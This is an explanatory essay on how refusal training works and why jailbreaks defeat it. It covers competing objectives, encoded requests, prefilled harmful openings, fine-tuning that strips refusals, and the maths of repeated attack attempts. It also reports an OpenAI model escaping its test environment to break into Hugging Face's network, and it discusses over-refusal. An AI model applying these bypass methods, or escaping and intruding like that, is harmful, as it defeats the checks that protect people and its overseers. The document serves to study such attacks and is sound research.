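# How Easily Jailbreaks Defeat RLHF, and Why Attackers and Ordinary Users See Different Outputs

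## How refusals are trained and what counts as a jailbreak

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now combine it with several newer methods to make their models useful and to make them decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that deliberately gets a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent.

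### From text predictor to chatbot

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. This training alone does not make the model an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because the internet also contains lists of questions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and it trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine candidate answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns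 a single number estimating how much a rater would like that answer. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers without a human reading them. An algorithm then adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

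Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. But the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned the rough preferences of a small group.

OpenAI did not train InstructGPT to refuse. When a user asked for something harmful, the training put helpfulness first, and Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they mostly follow instructions even when harm could result. When told to be maximally biased, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. RLHF strengthens whatever the raters reward, so someone has to decide to reward refusals for a model to learn them.

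### Where the refusals come from

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did so a month later. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two separate sets of comparisons. In one, paid crowdworkers asked the model for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other they tried to provoke it, for instance into helping to plan a bank robbery, and at each turn picked the *more harmful* reply, so that the conversation kept heading downhill and the researchers saw as much bad behaviour as possible. (They conceded that this is probably not the ideal way to teach good behaviour.)

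A reward model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance at judging the other, which suggests how strongly the two aims conflict. A reward model trained on both gave high scores to useful answers in general and to polite refusals when the request was harmful. Reinforcement learning then passed that pattern on to the chatbot. A trained refusal is therefore a learned tendency, in which the chatbot's weights make "I can't help with that" a likely reply to some requests and an unlikely reply to others. The chatbot does not check requests against a list of forbidden topics.

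The method also produced over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Anthropic's early assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. They replaced the human judgments of harm with an AI's. First, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against a written principle, and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. Then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and the researchers used those choices to train the reward model. Humans still judged helpfulness, but their contribution on harmlessness shrank to about ten written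 principles, which the researchers say they picked in a fairly ad hoc way.

Developers have changed their training methods several times since 2022. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that both RLHF and Constitutional AI use the written policy only to label examples, so the model never sees the policy and has to infer it. OpenAI instead trained its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, on the text of the policy itself. The company put the relevant rules into the prompt and collected answers whose reasoning cited them. It then removed the rules from the prompt and trained on the rest, so that the model had to recall the rules from memory. Next, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that could read the policy. In OpenAI's published example, a user writes a request for untraceable payments in a simple cipher, and the model decodes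 it, recognizes the trick, goes through the policy in its reasoning and refuses.

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved away from training models to choose between answering and refusing. Its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to light a firework. The user could be preparing a holiday display or building a bomb, so a model that guesses the intent and then either answers in full or refuses will serve one of them badly. The newer training scores the output instead. It penalises answers that break the policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards the most helpful of the safe answers, which may be general guidance without the specifics. OpenAI reports that when a model trained this way makes errors, they are less severe than those of a model trained to refuse. Jailbreaks have become harder to count as a result,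 because a reply can now partly answer and partly refuse.

Anthropic still works from written principles, but the list has grown into a long document that gives reasons. The current version, published in January 2026, includes a few absolute prohibitions for the gravest matters. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. People often still use "RLHF" for this whole family of methods, all of which put the refusal inside the model's weights.

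### Refusals are one layer of several

Safeguards, in the broad sense, are everything a chatbot company puts between a user and harmful output, including measures outside the model's weights. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. OpenAI describes similar safeguards for GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and detection and disruption of misuse after it occurs.

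A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes, so the company has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some cybersecurity requests that are probably benign, and that it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To the user, a blocked request looks like a refusal by the model, so someone who complains in 2026 that "RLHF has made the model prudish" may be complaining about a classifier that was not trained with RLHF.

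"RLHF was jailbroken" can describe an experiment on a model with no classifier around it, which measures only trained refusals. It can also describe an attack on a commercial product, where the attacker must get past both the refusals and the classifiers, and where monitoring may still get the account closed the next day. These results should not be averaged together. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, argues that safety has to cover much more than the model, except for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A model's own refusal to produce that material matters in any setting.

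### Four events that go by one name

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why their home wifi is slow, and the reply includes an offensive joke about the neighbors' nationality. This is an accidental harmful output, because the user did not seek it and did nothing to get past a refusal.

A model may comply with a harmful request even when the user asks outright and uses no trick. Bai and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Before they apply it, their model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack.

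A request counts as a jailbreak only if the user tricks the model into complying. For example, a model might refuse to help a user get into a neighbour's wifi, then agree when the user falsely claims to be a technician the neighbour hired to test the network. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that people make up credentials to jailbreak models, but notes that Claude usually cannot check them and that a user who lies takes on part of the blame for what follows.

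In the last case, the user changes the model instead of the prompt. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. A user trains one of these a little further on examples in which it answers everything, then asks about the neighbour's wifi in plain words. The model answers because the extra training has removed the refusal. In December 2023, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar pointed out in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that people had already publicly released models altered this way, and that research suggested further training could do the same to closed models. According to *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmful examples from one narrow domain can misalign a model broadly, and keeping safety training intact while a model adapts to new data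 remains an open problem.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email or web page that the user's assistant will read. This is a separate subject from jailbreaking because the attack targets the user.

The line between a plain request and a jailbreak is less clear than these examples suggest, because it depends on intent and a log records only words. A person who rewords a question after a refusal may be trying to get around the refusal or just explaining the question better. Answering a dubious question is also not always a failure, so a tester who records a harmful answer may have recorded the model doing what its developer intended. The constitution asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million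 means harm, because the requests are so dangerous. It should answer others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little with the answer. The constitution adds that Claude "is not the only safeguard against misuse" and need not behave as if it were.

Companies and hackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. People also often call it a jailbreak when a technique reveals a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions it receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes its system prompts.

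Among real jailbreaks, the most important difference is breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic adds a minor class for tricks that get only as far as the safety margin and so obtain something that was probably harmless anyway. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep them either narrow or very expensive to find.

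### Who is asking

Most people who use a chatbot never try to defeat its safeguards. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish these everyday users, whose only concern is that the product should not produce something vile unasked, from casual adversaries and determined attackers. A casual adversary wants something forbidden but has little skill, time or money to put into getting it, like a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Determined attackers will use skill and money and make many attempts. They range from a scammer who can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open-weight model to a government that can train its own model and does not need ChatGPT.

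Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks separates expertise in the harmful domain from expertise in handling language models, since a person can have one without the other. A skilled jailbreaker who knows nothing about networks may extract an answer they can't use, while a professional intruder who could use it may not know how to get it from the model.

The question "Can people defeat RLHF?" is therefore too broad to answer from the evidence. A more precise question would specify how many attempts and how much time and money an attack takes, which layers it has to get past, who is attacking (a teenager, a hobbyist who is good at writing prompts, or a funded team), and what the attacker gains. That gain is measured by uplift, meaning what a person can do with the output that they could not do with the tools they already had. Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell,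 a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had got a model to find the flaw back then would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that gets the same output from a model today rates zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

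## The argument that refusal training prevents accidents but does not stop determined people

Narayanan and colleagues argued that RLHF was never a defence against the people who were defeating it. They sorted chatbot users into everyday people, casual adversaries and determined attackers to answer a worry that was common in 2023. Researchers kept finding ways around RLHF, and some commentators concluded that safety was falling so far behind capability that the world should pause AI development. Narayanan and colleagues thought the research was good but the conclusion was wrong.

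### What RLHF is for

RLHF does protect people who want nothing harmful. GPT-3 could write a homework essay well before ChatGPT existed, but it also repeated stereotypes from its training data with very little prompting, and the authors think no company could have offered it to the public in that state. They write that RLHF "very substantially solved this problem". People could still get vile text out of a chatbot afterwards, but they had to try, and the authors criticize journalists who blame the developer when a user has tricked a chatbot into an insult. They give no figures for how rare accidents became, and their evidence is mostly commercial. ChatGPT became a huge product, whereas Meta had withdrawn its Galactica model within days of releasing it, a couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out.

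They call refusal training pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, because such people can use a model without refusals, either their own or an altered open-weight one. They think a ban on new open models would not help much, because the ones already in circulation were good enough for scams and disinformation. They would therefore focus on protecting attackers' targets, such as social media platforms and the code of important software.

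That leaves casual adversaries, who use a company's product and won't install and modify an open model. The company has defences besides the model's training, such as keeping users away from technical settings that weaken refusals, or scanning messages for the odd strings of characters that some attacks rely on. Any of these defences can fail, but refusals still help because they make misuse harder and give the other defences more chance to catch it.

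The analysis excludes safety classifiers. Its conclusion that training that shapes the model's own behaviour is "pointless" therefore does not automatically extend to a 2026 commercial product that also uses classifiers.

### Content moderation or software security

A broken refusal is more alarming if one compares it to a failure in software security than to one in content moderation. A single security hole can let an intruder destroy data permanently, so a defense that fails one time in a thousand is a bad one. A social media company expects to miss some posts, but it takes them down later and bans repeat offenders, and the typical miss does little damage.

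Narayanan and colleagues compare the plain chatbot to content moderation. By that standard trained refusals look good, since a model can often recognise a harmful request of a kind its developer never thought of, while moderators tend to lag far behind each new form of abuse. If the refusals fail, the company can fall back on what the platforms were already doing, which is to read the logs and block the offenders. (AI companies do ban accounts on this basis.)

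The authors did not apply the comparison with moderation to every case. They wrote that a chatbot with access to somebody's email should be treated as a software security problem, because one malicious message could make it hand over private data. They also warned that the comparison might stop fitting as AI systems gained autonomy. For catastrophic risks, they advised against relying on this kind of training at all until someone makes a fundamental breakthrough.

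### Why the lack of control might matter anyway

Scott Alexander had drawn nearly the opposite lesson a year earlier, in December 2022, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying certain offensive things, and the public had found thousands of ways to make it misbehave. Alexander asks readers to set aside whether they care about offensive chatbots. He is bothered that a leading company had some of the best people in the field try to prevent a behaviour it had chosen, and they failed. When he asked whether anyone had a better method in reserve for much smarter future systems, people admitted that they did not.

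Alexander bases part of his argument on a rough calculation. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence, and needed about 6,000 corrected mistakes to halve the model's failure rate. Alexander guesses that another 6,000 might halve it again. At that pace, 60,000 would halve it ten times, cutting failures about a thousandfold. That would be good enough for a chatbot that occasionally insults people, but not for a system in which a single failure would be a disaster.

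Alexander and the later essay agree more than their titles suggest. He predicts that OpenAI will bring its chatbots to roughly the usual level of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives" can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended. This is close to saying RLHF works on casual adversaries. But he expects the approach to collapse, even without malicious users, once a single failure would be disastrous or an AI is clever enough to behave well only while people are watching.

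In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues say they see no reason to expect a rogue AI to be more capable than people who use AI to do harm. They conclude that society will have to prepare for those people first, and that RLHF will not protect it from them.

This reply is weak on timing, because a developer runs its newest system in its own test environment before any criminal has something equally good. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with an interest in the cyber business, describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model discovered new software flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. No human attacker directed it. Alexander's point still holds, at least for systems that can do such things.

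### Whether attackers have another route

The argument that RLHF is pointless against determined people depends on their having another way to get harmful answers. Experiments from 2023, on models that are now obsolete, strongly suggested that they did. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's own customisation service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. The share of its answers to 330 harmful requests that got the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, 100 examples raised the share from 0.3% to 80%. Training on entirely harmless material also weakened the refusals, though less, so a business could weaken its own chatbot's refusals by accident.

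GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, was no more resistant. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) raised its rate of harmful answers from about 7% to 95% on 59 prohibited requests. They estimated the cost at under $245, and the fine-tuned model did almost as well as the original on standard tests of ability.

A company can make it harder to remove refusal training through its own fine-tuning service. OpenAI started filtering some harmful material out of customers' training data after Zhan and colleagues reported their result, although their examples still got through when they published. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded the weights to their own computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Monitoring, classifiers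 and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, which the developer permanently gives up by releasing the weights. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily.

By 2026 an attacker may not even need to retrain a model. AISI found that the refusals of recent open models hardly hindered its cyber tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally declined a task, the testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in their simulations, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits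 from the comparison with a competitor, but AISI has no such stake and had a similar experience with other open models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was slightly more favorable to the previous version, describing its performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This is evidence that attackers are interested, but nobody has counted the attacks that resulted.

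But determined people don't always use an open model just because they can. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that operators it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in what Booz Allen Hamilton calls the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. They presumably could have used an open model, but they went to the trouble of deceiving a commercial one with safeguards. If determined people prefer the better model, its safeguards do get in their way, even when the attack succeeds.

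Some researchers are trying to make open-weight models safer by building refusals that resist retraining. Another approach is to weaken the dangerous skills themselves. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured its new model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Removing a refusal cannot unlock a skill the model lacks, though someone with enough data might try to train it back in. Even after this reduction, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as a leading closed model of June 2026 at attacking three simulated networks. AISI had concluded in July that no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, although combining several could reduce the risk.

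The premise has held up, and the open route has become easier since 2023, but that doesn't show whether it leads to an equally good result.

### How far behind the open models are

If the best closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can, its safeguards are useful because they keep that ability from people who would otherwise have it. Narayanan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that scammers do not need the best model, which is surely right about scams. The answer is less convincing for breaking into computers, where new models can do things that models from a year before could not. The essay also leaves out attackers who fall between scammers and governments, such as a ransomware gang that may have plenty of money and a use for the best model but no means of training one.

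The gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models is small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a broad index on 3 December 2026 and found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, on its *Open-weight models* page, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

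These figures probably make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

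For hacking, which is where the best measurements of a dangerous skill exist, the lag is about half a year:

- AISI ran 70 short tasks and also a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
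- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's own index in October 2026 and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.
- AISI found in its later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro that the gap had broadly held. The model's weights came out in November, five months after the closed model it matched.

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability, because closed models improved in jumps. In April 2026, two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. Three months later, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). GLM-5.3 then set a record for open models in tests by the security firm Irregular, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage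 attacks at least once, but still trailed the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who had half a year to use it before GLM-5.3 arrived with a similar ability to build exploits unaided. In that time they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by the count of Fasano and colleagues. This counts against the suggestion that guarding a company's best model does nothing to hinder determined attackers when open models exist. But Anthropic gained this benefit by restricting access. If it had put the model on general sale and relied on trained refusals, hackers could have spent those months trying to jailbreak it. The episode therefore supports the essay's advice to look beyond the model's training.

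OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploits. Z.ai took a similar but temporary precaution with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Any such delay helps only for a while. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted it as accepting that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities in benign hands any longer.

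### Models that act

The comparison with content moderation was based on a chatbot whose text a person then has to read and use, but models that work as agents carry out the steps themselves. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Just opening a malicious web page in an unpatched browser would have let an attacker read the files on the user's computer.

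When an agent breaks into a computer, a moderator can't undo the harm the next morning by deleting a message. The fallback of reading logs and blocking offenders also works badly here. If the attacker uses a company's own service, the company may notice only after the files are gone, and if the attacker runs an open model, the company has no logs to read. Narayanan and colleagues did not claim the fallback would work in these cases, since they intended it for casual adversaries who use products. Their comparison still suits a chatbot that writes abusive messages, but for an agent that can break into a computer, the stricter standard of software security is right, as they partly expected.

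How much damage follows is less clear. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. A rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software then followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the word. He notes that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker must also get people to visit the page. A disclosure also means that someone found and reported a flaw, so a surge may partly reflect defenders' work.

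Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help when OpenAI's model broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated and says that developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Papadatos also says that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. The two disagree about whether the targets can adapt in time, and the essay's advice to defend the targets depends on the same question.

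## Why an attacker and an ordinary user see different behaviour from the same model

RLHF makes a model behave well on average over a collection of training prompts. An ordinary user's messages mostly resemble those prompts, so that user usually sees good behaviour. An attacker searches for a prompt on which the training did not work, and often needs only one.

### What the training optimises

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, which the developer tries to make as large as possible:

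E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The model under training, π, assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reference model, π₀, is often the version trained only by imitation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the model might drift towards answers that score well only because the reward model makes mistakes.

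If the model could take on any probabilities whatever, the objective would have an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it years after control theorists found the same form.

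Suppose a harmful request has only two possible answers, a harmful one and a refusal. The reference model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.2, the reward for the harmful answer is 5 points lower than for the refusal, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, which lowers them from 0.25 to about 0.0017. The trained model still gives the harmful answer about 0.17% of the time.

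This is a more than hundredfold reduction, but no finite reward gap would bring the figure to zero. Halving β would lower it to about one in 90,000, but would also let the model drift further towards the reward model's mistakes.

If we assume for now that the formula also holds for a reworded prompt, we can use it to estimate the effect of the new wording. If the wording raises the reference model's probability of complying to 0.99, the trained model complies 40% of the time, even though the reward gap is still 5. If the wording instead disguises the harm, so that the reward model would score the two answers only 1 point apart, the trained model complies about 8% of the time. A prompt that does both succeeds 97% of the time.

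But the formula may not hold for the new prompt. The E in the objective is an average over prompts from the training set, so a prompt outside that set contributes nothing to it. The model's behaviour on such a prompt depends on how well what it learned in training generalizes, which is usually well, but the objective does not guarantee it. Even within the training set, the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a small gain on many common prompts can outweigh a bad result on a rare one.

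### Where refusals fail to carry over

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work, and researchers still use both.

Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails *competing objectives*. A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two conflict with the third. One class of attack adds a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin. The model has learned to follow such instructions, and once it has written an agreeable opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues tested this with controls on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them when told to begin with an agreeable opening, but only 6% when told to begin with a plain greeting. Style rules that excluded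 common refusal phrases worked on 25% of the requests, while the reversed rules worked on none.

The second explanation, *mismatched generalisation*, is that a model learns from far more text than its safety training covers, so it picks up skills that safety training never addresses, such as reading encoded messages. When Wei and colleagues encoded the harmful requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not read the code. GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that bigger models would not solve the problem by themselves, and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot read a code, for instance, will miss a harmful request written in it.

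An attacker who could pick the best of 28 attacks for each of 32 requests succeeded on every request, against both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack worked on it.

Those models are now obsolete, and developers have since closed particular gaps. In OpenAI's own example, its reasoning models decode a request written in cipher and then refuse it. The two explanations have held up better than the attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both and reports support for the second from compound attacks, which combine techniques that the model can resist individually. Still, the categories are so broad that almost any successful attack can be placed in one of them afterwards, so the controls are better evidence for the explanations than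 the fact that attacks fit them. Wei and colleagues also admit that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they had no access to how the companies trained the models.

Wei and colleagues trace the competition between objectives to the training objective itself. InstructGPT's objective included the KL penalty and a term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well, so even safety training traded safety against those aims. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, also blame the penalty, because it ties the model to a reference model that still gives harmful answers some probability. They made a small change to the penalty so that, for harmful training prompts, it compared the model's output with the reference model's output on a safer version of the prompt. The average success rate of a range of attacks on an open model fell from 42% to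 37% on one test set and from 28% to 21% on another. The choice of reference therefore matters, but most of the attacks that had worked before still worked.

### Refusals a few words deep

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer.

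Researchers compared small, open Llama 2 and Gemma models that had been safety-trained with their base versions, which had not. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama model began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but this fell to 2% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Models learn from ordinary text that an opening apology is seldom followed by help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to begin with a refusal.

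The opening of an answer can also lead a safety-trained model to continue with harmful content. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after the opening of an answer. People who write example answers do not start to explain a burglary and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the model itself writes. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening that would be penalised, so it gets little practice in recovering from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions about how models continue text, the usual training updates concentrate on the early tokens and leave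 later ones close to the base model.

This explains much of the difference between what ordinary users and attackers see. Someone who asks a plain question lets the model choose the opening words of its reply, which safety training changed most. Many attacks target those words. This also helps explain why retraining removes refusals so easily. When Qi and colleagues retrained a Llama model on harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most.

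Developers can train models to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made their model more resistant to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and the 100th token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states already contain the information needed to detect a harmful answer partway through. The researchers interrupted a harmful answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that marker separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the longer the answer had run. A developer could use this signal to stop the answer while the model is writing it.

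A tester who sees a model refuse once does not learn how close it came to complying. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured this in four small open models. For each of 100 harmful requests, they followed at most the two most likely next tokens at every step for eight steps, then added up the probability of the branches that a judge model rated harmful. All four models refused every request when they always took the most likely token, but the harmful branches accounted for 21% of the probability in the Mistral model, 0.4% in each of two Qwen models and 0.2% in the Llama model.

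The ranking changed under attack. Mistral was by far the most likely to comply with plain harmful requests, but with the most effective of 18 stock jailbreak templates, the harmful share was about 91% for both Qwen models, 78% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. A developer who tests only plain requests could therefore pick the wrong model for resisting attackers. Eight tokens can show that a model has started to comply, but not whether the rest of the answer would be useful. Kapoor and colleagues checked their measure by drawing 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and the combinations with higher harmful probability generally produced more harmful answers.

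### A worked example with invented numbers

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot gives one harmful answer per million ordinary prompts, and each of its billion users sends 2,000 prompts a year. Each user has a 0.2% chance of seeing a harmful answer that year. Together, the users send two trillion prompts and receive two million harmful answers. Almost all of them would find the chatbot safe, even though newspapers would have plenty of failures to report.

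An attacker chooses prompts for their chance of success. If each one works 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent tries all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success. Although each prompt fails 99% of the time, the model still misbehaves ten thousand times as often per prompt as it does for ordinary users.

If each try also carries a 2% chance that the company bans the account, the attacker gets about 50 tries on average before a ban, and the chance of succeeding first falls to about 34%. (The formula is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02 − 0.0002), which counts a success even if the same try triggers the ban.) Monitoring has cut the attacker's chances by nearly two thirds without making the model harder to trick. But an attacker who can open eight accounts in turn is back at 96%, so the benefit depends heavily on how easily a banned person can return.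 A ban also doesn't take back an answer the attacker has already copied.

All of this assumes that the tries are independent, and they usually are not:

- Failures among ordinary users probably cluster. Someone who often writes about a delicate subject may meet several, in which case the two million harmful answers reach fewer than two million people.
- The attacker's 1% may be an average over very different requests. In the extreme case, one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. Then 300 tries at a randomly chosen request succeed 1% of the time, not 95%.
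- Attackers learn from what the model says, so a later try may have a better chance than an earlier one.
- A run of similar suspicious messages may attract more attention than each would alone, so the risk of a ban can rise as the attack goes on.

The second of these has received the most mathematical attention.

### Repeated attempts and rare failures

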